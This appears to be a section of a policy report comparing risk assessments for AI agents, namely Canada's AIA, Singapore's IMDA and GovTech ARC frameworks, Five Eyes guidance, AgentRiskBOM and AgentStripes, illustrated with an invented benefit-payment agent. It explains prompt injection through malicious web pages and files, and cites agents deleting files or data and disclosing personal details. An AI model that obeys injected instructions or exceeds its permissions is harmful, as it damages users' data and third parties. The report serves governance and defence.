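The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the full wording of the questions. A department says whether the programme serves "equity denied groups" and, if so, names them and explains how it will protect them. The department uses four-point scales to rate possible effects on individuals' rights; their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; their health; and their economic interests. It also rates the effect of wrongly including or overlooking someone.

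Two more scales rate the impact of a decision from "reversible" to "irreversible" and from brief to perpetual. For the benefit agent, the right answer depends on how far the department traces the consequences. Staff can restart a payment within a day, but a family already evicted may not get its home back. The department has to choose one answer for both scenarios, although it can explain the choice in a text box.

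Many of the questions refer to "clients", the people and businesses that a department serves. The adult son whose income the agent looks up is not a client. He could count under the scales for effects on "individuals". But the question about who will suffer the most serious negative impacts covers only clients, so a department could answer it carefully and still leave him out.

The department must also state whether it consulted the clients the system will affect most and the clients or communities it will affect adversely, and explain why if it did not. This requirement is firmer than the EU's Article 27, but consultation has little effect on the score. A department can get the full deduction without consulting anyone if it earns at least 62 of the 67 points available for other mitigation measures.

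### Published assessments

There appear to be few systematic studies of the published assessments, but individual assessments show how departments answer the questions. The fullest example is Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that sorted a backlog of old employment insurance claims. The model predicted whether recalculating a claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that staff could close the unchanged claims without recalculating them.

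Under version 0.9.1 of the questionnaire, the model scored 27 points and reached Level II. Fourteen of those points came from questions about data. The answers on reversibility, duration, rights, health and economic interests added one point each, the lowest score the department gave for any effect on people.

The department answered that its clients were not "particularly vulnerable", although employment insurance supports people who have lost their jobs. That answer added no points, and the 2025 wording would make it harder to give because departments now have to consider specific groups.

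It also rated the effect on claimants' economic interests as "little to no impact". It estimated that, in the worst case, a claimant entitled to more money would lose a median of $300 or an average of $900. An average three times the median suggests that a few people would lose far more than $900. Even $300 matters to some people without a job.

The evidence on accuracy is weak too. The department reported that about 10 per cent of claims would change and that the model identified unchanged claims with 90 per cent accuracy. If that means 90 per cent of the claims it labelled "no change" were correct, the model did no better than labelling every claim "no change". The assessment doesn't include the error counts needed to check this.

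The department consulted five internal groups, including legal and privacy staff, but nobody outside the government. It recorded some useful safeguards, such as an appeal process, human overrides and a log of the model version used for each decision. Because it published its answers and reasons, outsiders can find the weak ones.

A later Employment and Social Development Canada assessment covered a similar employment insurance project under version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire. The project scored 30 points but reached only Level I, which required no peer review, probably because the newer questionnaire had a higher maximum score. Readers therefore can't compare raw scores from different versions, and even a difference in levels may reflect a change in the questionnaire.

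Publication also has limits. The immigration department, IRCC (2023), assessed a system for work permits at Level II, with 52 points. It stated in the assessment that the public might not be allowed to see the system's rules, because it wanted to protect the integrity of the immigration system. Secrecy can stop applicants from gaming the rules, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the department's assurance that the rules are non-discriminatory.

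The assessments cover only some of the government's AI systems. To build its first public AI register, the government had to combine them with access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other records. Many AI systems don't need an assessment because they play no part in administrative decisions, but readers can't tell from the portal alone whether a department has failed to publish a required one.

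### Whether the score is valid

The main objection to the AIA is that departments score their own systems and get a number that looks more precise than it is. A total of 87 is meaningful only if the weights reflect real differences in harm. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the Secretariat's team calls the AIA a work in progress and has changed how it is scored. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, a critique of algorithmic impact assessments in general, calls the idea compelling but concludes that it "leaves more questions than answers".

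The Secretariat makes the problem worse by telling departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation, since an unknown safeguard earns no points, but not for risk. A department that had never checked how long the harm from a wrongful suspension could last would choose "brief" and get a lower risk score than one that had found that it could lead to evictions. R-BED, the evaluation framework, rules out this kind of silent zero.

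Peer review provides some protection against inaccurate answers. The Secretariat's *Complete the review checklist* has reviewers check whether the answers are accurate, whether documents support them and whether any discrepancies point to a different impact level. But the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires a review only from Level II upwards, so a department that underestimates its system's risks enough to get a Level I rating avoids the review that might have caught the mistake.

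The Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* reports that stakeholders asked for external oversight and open data on departments' compliance. The Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that each responsible assistant deputy minister sign a report confirming compliance, and that the Secretariat publish an annual summary. A signature would make someone accountable, but the evidence would still be declared by the department that runs the system.

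The case for the AIA is that the impact level sets duties that departments don't choose for themselves. Every department answers the same questions and publishes the results. NIST's framework and Article 27 attach no such duties to a severe risk, but in Canada the agent can't make the final decision once the score reaches 51 per cent.

That is a good reason to keep using the score to assign duties, but not to treat it as a measurement of risk. The Secretariat could test the score's weights by comparing scores with the number of decisions that departments later reverse. The draft amendments would have departments document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, which would supply much of the data. Until someone tests the weights, a department with a score near a boundary would be wise to follow the higher level's duties.

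### ISO/IEC 42005 and the tools of agents

Unlike Canada's assessment, the international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 sets no score. It is voluntary guidance for any organisation that develops or uses AI. The organisation describes the system, its data, its model and its deployment environment, identifies the people and groups the system may affect, and considers benefits and harms, including harms from foreseeable misuse. The organisation also chooses its own scales for judging impacts and its own thresholds for sensitive uses. This avoids false precision and lets the benefit office treat a missed rent payment and an eviction as separate harms. However, two offices with the same agent could reach different conclusions, and neither would have to publish its assessment or take on any particular duty as a result.

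Neither approach deals properly with an agent's tools. Under ISO/IEC 42005, an organisation could list them among the system's capabilities, but the guidance does not treat permissions separately. In the AIA, the closest questions are whether the system can "trigger specific actions" and whether it will interface with other IT systems. A department would answer "yes" to the second even if its agent could only read the income register, and would give the same answer if the agent could also stop payments. Another question, about granting and revoking access permission to the system, covers who may use the agent, not what the agent may do.

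The audit questions are more useful. They cover whether the department records every decision, the system version behind it and any human override. None covers whether it records each tool call, so a department could answer "yes" to all of them and still be unable to find the income lookup that led to a wrongful suspension.

This gap matters because departments have begun to assess AI assistants. The Government of Canada's portal lists an assessment for one meant to help clear a backlog of federal pay cases. A department could describe such a system's tools and permissions in the text boxes, where peer reviewers and the public would see them, but written explanations earned no points in the employment insurance assessment. An agent that can suspend one payment at a time could therefore get the same score as one that can suspend all 12,000 at once.

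## Singapore's two frameworks for AI agents

Two frameworks from Singapore distinguish agents with different permissions better than Canada's questionnaire does, because they cover what an agent can change and whether anyone can undo the change. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's media and technology regulator, wrote general guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds digital services for the state, developed a more technical method that ends in a scored risk register.

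Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the IMDA guidance in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to her ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA released version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. IMDA describes the document as an overview of risks and emerging best practices, and says organisations remain accountable for what their agents do. The law firm Bird & Bird (2026) advises organisations to check their current and planned agents against the framework for gaps, and to update their policies and training.

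### Factors that raise impact or likelihood

IMDA separates an agent's "action-space", which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which is the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach a goal. If a caseworker has to confirm each suspension, the benefit agent has less autonomy but the same tools.

Before deployment, an organisation weighs an agent's risks against its benefits. IMDA lists factors that affect a harm's severity and factors that affect its probability. The last column below describes the invented benefit agent as the office first planned it, with no caseworker to confirm suspensions.

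| Factor | Raises | What the organisation considers | Benefit agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Impact | How much error the setting tolerates; how many critical processes rely on the agent | Very little tolerance, because the money pays rent |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Access to personal or confidential data; whether memory keeps it between sessions | Any resident's income; notes on past cases |
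| Scope of actions | Impact | Whether the agent only reads or also changes things; how many actions it can take | Sends letters and suspends payments |
| Reversibility | Impact | How easily people can undo a change | Staff can restart a payment but can't recall a letter |
| Access to outside systems | Both | Leaks and disruption (impact); attacks and untrusted content (likelihood) | Letters go to the public; attachments come from the public |
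| Autonomy | Likelihood | Fixed procedure or the agent's own judgement | Decides alone whether an income mismatch justifies suspension |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Number of steps and depth of analysis | Reads forms, matches identities, compares incomes |
| Outside provider or operator (new in May) | Likelihood | How much the organisation can see and control | The model's supplier won't disclose its tests |
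| System complexity (new in May) | Likelihood | Several agents, feedback loops | One agent, but its notes influence later cases |

This list is a better starting point for an agent than NIST's Map categories, which have no obvious place for permissions or memory. Its split between impact and likelihood factors is less convincing. Scope of actions appears only under impact, but an agent with more tools also has more ways to go wrong. Without the payment control, for example, a wrongful suspension could not happen. An office that follows the list too literally might decide that a new tool makes errors worse but no more likely.

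IMDA gives no scale for the factors and no rule for combining them. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) observes that the framework classifies risks by the type of harm that follows when an agent malfunctions: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. Unlike in Canada, an organisation therefore doesn't end up with a level that triggers particular duties.

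The likelihood factors describe an agent's design and surroundings, so, like Canada's score, they don't reflect how often the agent makes mistakes. IMDA covers error rates later, under testing and monitoring, and tells organisations to return to the risk assessment if monitoring reveals an anomaly.

### Limits, approvals and changes

Once an organisation has chosen a suitable use, IMDA recommends giving the agent only the tools and data it needs. It prefers limits that software enforces to limits that depend on the agent obeying a prompt. If the benefit office writes "suspend no more than 20 payments a day" in the agent's instructions, the agent could misread the rule or an attacker could persuade the agent to ignore it. A cap in the payment system would hold in both cases. A risk register should state which kind of limit the office has, since the same description could fit both.

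Another rule is that people should not give an agent wider permissions than their own. If a caseworker may look up only the people on her own cases, an agent acting for her should have the same restriction. The benefit agent, which can look up any resident, would break this rule.

For sensitive or irreversible actions, IMDA recommends human approval and regular checks on whether the approval works. It suggests measuring how often people reject the agent's proposals and how long they take to decide. These figures would help the benefit office, but they are ambiguous. If caseworkers reject one proposed suspension in 200, the agent may be very accurate or the caseworkers may have stopped checking the proposals. The office could find out by having a second caseworker recheck a sample without seeing the first decision.

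IMDA's advice on changes is more specific than the rules in the EU and Canada. It advises organisations to define what triggers a review, and its examples include model updates, tool modifications, a new business context and degraded performance. Rewording a prompt may need only a light review, while a change to the agent's autonomy may need a full one. A change that affects high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment. Giving the agent permission to restart payments would clearly trigger a review. The gradual growth of the agent's memory is not among the examples, so the office would have to add it as a trigger or wait until performance got worse.

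The organisation then decides whether the residual risk is tolerable. As with NIST's framework, it sets the limit itself.

### Two case studies: Dayos and OCBC

The May version added case studies from organisations that already use agents. Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells business automation, built an agent to handle all its internal IT requests. Before launch, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the request types into three tiers.

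| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | Limit on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 per cent | Password resets, access requests | Acts once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30 per cent | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 3 | 10 per cent | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | May not act |

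This shows clearly how a risk record can be used to set a limit on an agent. Dayos assesses each type of request separately, so a harmless password reset doesn't need the same approval as a security change. However, none of the three questions concerns likelihood, and one of the classifications is doubtful. Dayos treats everything in Tier 1 as fully reversible, including access requests. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but can't undo the disclosure if someone has already read a confidential file.

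If the benefit office asked the same questions, it would find that a suspension is severe and only partly reversible. It would also find human review feasible, since 1,200 suspensions a year is about five each working day. Suspensions would therefore belong in Tier 2 and require a caseworker's approval.

OCBC, a Singaporean bank, set much tighter limits. Its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, uses agents to draft memos on the source of a client's wealth. The agents read documents such as tax submissions, company reports and dividend statements, and compare them with internal guidelines. OCBC describes three limits:

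- Each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting figures, drafting or checking.
- The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them.
- They make no decisions on credit, risk or whether to accept a client. People review the work at critical points and approve the final memo.

An auditor could verify most of this by checking which tools the agents have. It is much harder to verify that the reviewers catch mistakes. If an agent leaves out a property document, a reviewer who reads only the memo may never notice.

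Neither case study reports how often the agents were wrong. Dayos says it retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year, but it gives no results from the two-weekly audits. Both accounts are self-reported by organisations with a reason to present their systems well, and Dayos sells the platform it describes. The case studies are useful examples of how to set limits, but they don't prove that the limits work.

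### GovTech's route from capabilities to controls

GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework is for central governance teams that have to approve many different agents. The agency put a first version online in July 2025, according to GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, and a paper followed in December. The paper, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, starts from three elements of an agent:

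- **Components** are the language model, tools, instructions and memory.
- **Design** covers how several agents work together, their roles and access controls, and monitoring.
- **Capabilities** are the actions the system can carry out on its own. There are 13, including internet search, business transactions, code execution, and file and data management.

The assessor combines an element with a way of failing and a hazard. An agent can fail by itself, an outsider can manipulate it, or a tool can malfunction. The nine categories of hazard include data breaches and discriminatory content. For example, "overwhelming the database with poor, inefficient, or repeated queries" combines the file and data capability, a failure of the agent, and damage to an application or its infrastructure.

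GovTech's draft register lists 46 risks, each with recommended controls. Organisations must adopt the most basic controls as written and should adopt or adapt the standard ones. The rest are best practice for high-risk systems.

The organisation then scores each applicable risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood in the particular setting. It sets a minimum for each score, and a risk that reaches both minimums is "relevant" and requires controls. Finally, it judges the residual risk.

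GovTech chose capabilities over individual tools as the main unit because there are too many tools, and they change too quickly, for each to have its own rules. This makes the register manageable but hides differences between permissions. A tool that reads one folder and a tool that can delete every file both fall under file and data management, so the assessor has to express the difference in the scores.

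It also suggests keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps a register from filling with speculation, but it leaves little room for harms without precedent, which Kaplan and Garrick would put under "other". Agents are new, so some of their worst failures may not have happened yet.

### The Researcher example

The paper applies the method to Researcher, an imaginary agent that searches the web and writes reports. The company that runs it sets a minimum of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. These are some of the published scores:

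| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Main reasons | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks capability or reliability | 4 | 4 | Weaker models make more errors and are easier to attack, especially with long texts | Yes |
| Prompt injection through malicious websites | 4 | 5 | It has happened in practice, and an attacker needs no access to the system | Yes |
| False or invented content | 4 | 5 | Accuracy is a core feature, and models often invent facts on specialised topics | Yes |
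| Weak authentication and authorisation of tools | 1 | 1 | The agent takes no privileged actions and uses trusted search tools | No |
| Overly permissive roles | 1 | 1 | The agent has no access to restricted data or files | No |

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page containing an instruction to ignore the user. Researcher reads whatever its searches return, so anyone who can publish a web page can attempt this.

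The written reasons are the best part of the register. An auditor can check "No privileged actions" against the list of tools, and anyone who later adds a tool can see whether the score still holds, which they couldn't tell from a 1 without an explanation.

The thresholds are a more serious weakness because a risk must reach the minimum score for both impact and likelihood to count as relevant. If the benefit office used Researcher's thresholds, the fault that stops all 12,000 payments would score 5 for impact but only 1 for likelihood, because its chance of happening is 1 in 1,000 a year. The office would mark it as not relevant, and the method would require no controls for it. An earlier example on GovTech's website multiplies the two scores and keeps only risks above 9, so it would also exclude this fault, which scores 5. The office could fix this by adding a rule that any risk with an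 impact of 5 is relevant.

The example's records are also inconsistent. The main text reports 38 applicable risks, of which 10 are relevant, while the detailed table contains 28 entries, of which nine are relevant. Only three risks are marked relevant in both. Two of the 10 in the main text have numbers that don't exist in the 46-item register, possibly because GovTech renumbered it between drafts. These errors do no harm in an imaginary example, but they could lead a real organisation to apply controls for the wrong risks.

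### Adding one tool to Researcher

Suppose the company lets Researcher save its reports on a shared drive, using a tool that can read, change and delete any file there. Researcher gains the file and data management capability, which adds four risks from the register: deleting files, overloading databases, exposing sensitive data and prompt injection through files. Some existing scores also change. The new scores below are invented.

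| Risk | Published score (impact, likelihood) | With the file tool |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks capability or reliability | 4, 4: relevant | 5, 4: relevant |
| Prompt injection through malicious websites | 4, 5: relevant | 5, 5: relevant |
| Weak authentication and authorisation of tools | 1, 1: not relevant | 4, 3: not relevant |
| Overly permissive roles | 1, 1: not relevant | 4, 4: relevant |
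| Unintended deletion or overwriting of files | Does not apply | 4, 4: relevant |

The model and the websites are the same as before, but an error or an attack that could once spoil a report can now destroy the company's files. The paper scores file deletion by Vibe Coder, an imaginary coding agent, at 3 for impact because the agent works only in a test environment, and at 4 for likelihood because a real coding agent had already deleted data in a similar way. Deleting files from a live shared drive should score higher for impact.

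Weak authentication is the most worrying row. Its impact rises from 1 to 4 because the agent now takes privileged actions, but its likelihood of 3 is below the company's minimum of 4. The method would therefore not require authentication controls for a tool that can delete every file on the drive. The same risk would be relevant under Vibe Coder's thresholds, which are 3 for both scores.

The register also splits the worst scenario across two rows. Instructions on a malicious web page could lead Researcher to delete files, which combines prompt injection with the deletion risk. The paper acknowledges that capabilities can interact in this way but leaves such combinations to the review of residual risk. An assessor who works through the register one row at a time could easily miss them.

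The most effective response is to restrict the tool so that Researcher can only add new files to one folder. Researcher then couldn't delete or overwrite anything, and most of the original scores would be reasonable again. GovTech's register similarly recommends giving no write access unless strictly necessary, requiring human approval for destructive changes, and providing a way to recover earlier versions.

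A change to the benefit agent would be harder to notice. Suspending and restarting payments probably both count as business transactions, so the office could give the agent permission to restart them without adding a capability. No new risks would appear in the register, and somebody would have to remember to rescore the existing ones.

### Who assigns the scores

Under ARC, developers normally declare their system's capabilities, risks and controls on a standard form, and a central team validates and audits the answers. The developers know the system best, but they also want approval to launch it, so the central team's check is important.

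GovTech has also automated much of the scoring. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes a web tool that reads a description of an agent or its public code. A language model selects the capabilities and proposes a score and a reason for each risk. Users then review and edit the results, so people remain responsible for the assessment.

Reading the code can reveal tools that a developer forgot to mention, but it may miss permissions set elsewhere, such as in the payment system's settings. The proposed scores could also discourage developers from thinking independently, because a developer who sees a plausible score of 2 has little incentive to argue for a 4. IMDA warns that people tend to over-trust automated systems that have been reliable in the past.

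### Whether assessors would agree

GovTech has not published a test in which several people score the same agent with ARC, but its own examples show some variation. The detailed table for Researcher lists the inability to audit failures twice, with an impact of 1 in one place and 2 in the other. In GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers*, an agent that checks facts gets 2 for both impact and likelihood on weak tool authentication, because it "has no privileged actions". Researcher gets 1 for both, with much the same explanation. Neither difference affects which controls apply, and the two agents are not identical. However, one point can matter near a threshold. If another assessor gave Researcher's model a likelihood of 3 instead of 4, that risk would no longer require controls.

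Studies of other scoring methods suggest that agreement depends heavily on how concrete the questions are:

- Two assessors in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) rated the strength of security controls 30 times on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60 per cent of cases and were within one level in 96.7 per cent. They disagreed mostly where the documentation described a control but there was nothing they could inspect.
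- In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI's responses on mental health. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their reliability was only 0.16 for the likelihood of harm and 0.19 for its severity. The disagreement was systematic, because the experts held different views of what the AI should be doing at all.
- Eight people in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) rated threats to a payment protocol for agents. They reproduced the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings, or 92.5 per cent. They practised on two examples and answered 21 detailed questions about each threat, and the researchers worked out the band from their answers.

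ARC's scales run from "minimal" to "catastrophic" and from "very rare" to "very likely". ARC doesn't define these levels further, so its scores probably vary more than those in *Beyond the Mandate*. An organisation could reduce the variation by attaching numbers to the levels. For the benefit office, a likelihood of 4 might mean between 10 and 100 wrongful suspensions a year. Assessors could then check their scores against the logs.

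But agreement would not prove the scores were correct. If all the assessors believed that caseworkers catch every wrong suspension, they would agree on a likelihood that was too low.

### What validation exists

The paper describes ARC as conceptual, with worked examples but "no empirical evaluation yet", and leaves validation of the risks and controls to future work.

The available evidence comes from a small pilot of ARCvisor inside GovTech. Participants from governance and engineering teams used it on real agents the agency was considering. They rated its usability at 4.8 out of 5 and its accuracy at 4.4, and all of them said it at least halved the time an assessment took. One said ARCvisor had missed a capability. Foo and colleagues acknowledge the small sample but don't say how many people took part.

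The accuracy rating measures whether users found the assessment convincing, not whether the risks later materialised. For coverage, users judged whether ARCvisor had found all the "intuitively obvious" risks. A risk register is most valuable for the risks that are not obvious, and a user survey can't show how many of those ARCvisor missed. A better test would be to run ARCvisor on earlier descriptions of agents that went on to cause incidents, and count how many of the failures it identifies.

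IMDA has even less evidence. It based its framework on consultation and case studies, and does not report whether organisations that follow the framework have fewer incidents.

### People who are affected but are not users

Both frameworks focus on the organisation and its users. IMDA's framework devotes one of its four main parts to users and divides them into people who interact with an agent and people who use one in their own work. It recommends telling them what the agent can do, how it handles their data and whom to contact if they are unhappy with a decision. In the benefit office, caseworkers would receive training and a claimant who talked to the agent would be told whom to contact, but the landlord and the adult son whose income the agent looks up would get neither information nor training.

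IMDA's examples of harm do include people outside these groups, such as a patient whose appointment is booked for the wrong date or an applicant who loses a grant through bias. But none of the factors for assessing impact covers who is affected or how many. The closest is the number of business processes that depend on the agent, which is one for the benefit agent, even though that process pays 12,000 households.

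In one of the May case studies, Google and three Singaporean agencies tested agents that operate a computer on tasks that included applying for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details irrelevant to the application. If a claimant had mentioned a relative's illness, the agent could have passed that information to a government office without the relative knowing.

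ARC has a similar limitation. Its hazards include data breaches and biased decisions, which can harm anyone. But the category for physical and psychological harm is called "compromise user safety" and refers only to users. If a family loses its rent money because the agent confused two residents, that harm doesn't fit any of the nine categories well.

The scores reflect the same point of view. The risk that Researcher repeats personal information scores only 2 for impact, because everything it finds is already on the public internet, which "limits the liability and impact". That may be true for the company, but it is less true for a woman hiding from a violent former partner if Researcher combines her employer, her running club and a photograph of her street in one report. The benefit office could correct for this by recording in its register who bears each harm and scoring the impact on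 that person separately from the impact on the office.

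## Inventories of an agent's tools, permissions and memory

GovTech's register groups an agent's tools into broad capabilities, so the register may stay the same when an agent gains a permission. An organisation that wants to notice such a change needs an inventory of what the agent can read, change, trigger and remember, in enough detail to compare this month's version with last month's.

Cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States call for records of this kind in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They released the guidance on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks of agents into five types. The last column of the table below matches each type with records they recommend elsewhere in the guidance.

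| Type of risk | Example | Records that help |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A calendar agent can read everyone's meetings, not just its user's | Registry of agents, with the role of each; log of changes to privileges |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on access checks from start-up after an attacker has taken over its scheduling component | Registry of third-party components; parts list for the software |
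| Behaviour | An agent told to install a security patch and "clean up" deletes the firewall logs | Approved objectives; explicit list of forbidden actions |
| Structural | Agents pass unclear tasks to each other until one picks a malicious tool | List of approved tools and versions |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it | Logs of tool calls, results and exchanges between agents |

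The agencies' most useful recommendation is that an organisation should periodically compare its registry with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent the registry doesn't list. This gives staff a strong reason to keep the registry current, since an unlisted agent stops working. The agencies also recommend that any authority an agent passes on should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

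The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the benefit agent however well the office documented it. They don't prescribe a common format for the registries, so two offices could describe the same agent in ways that can't be compared.

### AgentRiskBOM: a parts list for an agent's authority

Software companies already have a standard type of inventory, the software bill of materials (SBOM). It lists a program's components so that a company can quickly find out whether it uses one with a newly discovered flaw. An AI bill of materials covers the model, its training data and related details. Neither inventory would show that the benefit agent can suspend a payment.

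*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, June 2026) proposes a separate file that records what an agent is authorized to do and links to the existing parts lists for everything else. The file has ten groups of fields. Whoever fills it in can mark a field as unknown or not applicable, and doesn't have to disclose secret prompts or passwords. Software can check that the file is well formed and compare two versions of it.

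The example entry below describes the benefit agent after the office capped suspensions at 20 a day and required a caseworker to confirm each one. The last column suggests where the office could verify each item and is not part of the format.

| Field group | Entry | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Housing-benefit agent, version 3; owner is the head of benefits; high importance | Registry of agents |
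| Model | Supplier's language model, with its version number | Supplier's notices |
| Prompts and policy | Code that changes if anyone edits the instructions; claimants' attachments are untrusted | Stored instructions |
| Tools | Reads applications and any resident's income; sends letters; suspends payments but can't restart them. Its payment login also permits changes to bank details | Settings of each connected system |
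| Memory and data | Reads and writes notes on past cases; retention period unknown | Case memory |
| Orchestration | At most 30 steps per case; can't browse the web or run code | Agent's settings |
| Autonomy and authority | Sends letters without approval; a caseworker confirms suspensions; a named manager can stop the agent | Payment system; approval records |
| Other agents | Not applicable | Network connections |
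| Audit | Logs tool calls and approvals, but not new notes in memory | Sample of logs |
| Provenance | Date, author and link to the software parts list | File history |

This entry reveals two problems. First, the payment login permits more actions than the tool that uses it. The agent can't change bank details today, but it could if someone added a tool that used the same login. Second, the office keeps no log of what the agent writes to memory. If a wrong note about one family influenced later cases, nobody could find out when the agent wrote it.

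The format has no field for affected parties. The adult son whose income the agent looks up is covered only by the words "any resident", and the landlord is not mentioned. The office would still need its Map record or its fundamental rights assessment to find out who could be harmed.

### What the AgentRiskBOM evaluation measured

Dutta and Moharir completed the file for 13 open-source agents, including coding agents, agents that retrieve documents before answering, and multi-agent systems. All 13 files were well formed, and for each type of agent, more than three-quarters of the fields had content on average. This is good evidence that the format suits quite different products.

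The evaluation of AgentRiskBOM used 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as missing approval, memory leakage and misuse of credentials. For each category, it listed the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk and checked which documents contained them. AgentRiskBOM exposed 100 per cent of the applicable risk categories, compared with 10.5 per cent for a view resembling a software parts list and 20.9 per cent for one resembling an AI parts list.

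The perfect score means less because the same researchers chose both the categories and the fields. A reviewer needs a field for approval rules to notice a missing approval. AgentRiskBOM has one because its designers already considered missing approvals important, while a software parts list was designed to track software components and has none. The comparison shows that the new format can express these risks and the older ones mostly can't, but not that agents with worrying entries cause more harm or that the 14 categories include the failures that will matter most. Dutta and Moharir accept much of this, calling the scenarios a "coverage instrument" and not a test of whether attacks succeed.

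A better test of coverage would use risks that someone else had chosen, such as those in incident reports written after the format was finished. To test whether scores predict incidents, researchers would have to score many agents in advance and then count the incidents.

The risk scores should be read with similar caution. Seven of the 13 agents fell into the high-risk quadrant, which combines high autonomy with powerful tools. Dutta and Moharir also calculated an overall score from autonomy, tools, data sensitivity, external exposure, memory and weak governance. The mean was 53.5 out of 100, and only AutoGPT, at 71, reached the "High" band. A manager deciding which agents to review would therefore select seven using the quadrant but only one using the band.

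A second formula ranked the agents in a similar order (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings) but gave the same label as the first only 46 per cent of the time. The researchers recommend using the score to decide what to review first, not to approve agents.

The format may be most useful for detecting changes. Dutta and Moharir made 33 alterations to the files, such as adding a tool, removing an approval or turning off a log, and their software found and correctly classified all of them. But they didn't test changes to running agents. If an engineer gave the benefit agent's login more access and forgot to update the file, the software would find nothing. The office could reduce this problem by generating as much of the file as possible from its systems' live settings.

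### AgentStripes: checking the evidence in the code

A file that the agent's owner completes is declared evidence. In October 2026, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, took a different approach and graded agents by the evidence in their public code and documentation. They rate 40 capabilities of a released version from 0 to 3, where a capability might be a limit on the length of a run or a rule that certain actions need approval. They grade the strength of the evidence separately and combine the two:

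credit = (rating ÷ 3) × evidence weight

Documentation usually has a weight of 0.5, code 0.7 and independent testing 1. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation therefore earns 0.50, slightly more than an adequate one in the code, which earns 0.47. This is a weakness, because a developer can gain credit by describing a safeguard that does not exist. The total score and a set of minimum requirements then determine the release's level, from zero to seven "stripes". A release can't get more than two stripes without evidence from actual runs.

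The sample consisted of 30 public GitHub repositories. All were mainly in Python, had at least 500 stars and had been active since April. Three Claude models acted as judges, reading selected files from each repository and quoting evidence for their ratings. Software found 99 per cent of the quotations in the files, but nobody has yet tested whether they supported the ratings. The researchers did not run the agents for these ratings, so two stripes was the highest possible result. Seventeen repositories received one stripe and one received two. The other 12 had no definite level because the judges had not seen all the necessary files.

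#### Purpose, limits and permissions

All 30 releases documented their purpose to at least a basic standard, so a newcomer could learn something about what each agent does and for whom. Of the 22 that met all the basic requirements, 17 had only documentation as evidence of purpose. Documentation is natural evidence for a capability that consists of writing something down, but it doesn't show whether the agent keeps to its stated purpose.

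Naik and colleagues treat limits less strictly. Documenting an agent's prohibited uses or known weaknesses counts towards the score, but no level requires it, so a release can earn stripes without stating any limits. For a risk assessor, limits should be the stricter requirement, because a benefit office can usually guess what a form-reading agent is for, but not that it fails on handwriting.

The findings on permissions are more worrying. The judges could rate 28 releases on least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires), and they rated only 14 adequate or better. The study's version of the method counts least privilege only when it raises the score, so giving an agent far too much access doesn't lower it. Naik and colleagues plan to change this rule.

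They also found safeguards that existed but were off by default. Six of the seven agent-building toolkits in the sample fell short on safety, three of them only for this reason. An inventory should therefore record which safeguards are on in the organisation's own installation, because a toolkit can support human approval even if no caseworker ever sees a suspension.

#### How far to trust the levels

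When a new panel of judges read the same files, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. In an earlier comparison, where the selection of files also changed for most repositories, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. The researchers revised their rules after seeing the first results, and they have not tested whether agents with more stripes cause fewer incidents. The individual findings, with their quotations, are therefore more useful to a buyer than the level.

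Public code also can't show how a particular organisation has set up an agent. If the benefit office had built its agent from one of these repositories, AgentStripes could check whether the code supports approvals, but it could not detect that the office's payment login also gives access to bank details. The office needs both kinds of record and must replace them when they go out of date. An AgentStripes result expires with each new release, but the agent can also change between releases.

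### Banking: when the agent changes but the record doesn't

Banks have long kept inventories of their models, and agents are making this harder. The American bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on an internal platform. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues point out in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) that an agent's risk shifts whenever its model, tools, credentials or environment change. An agent can therefore exceed its original limits without anyone at the bank deciding that it should.

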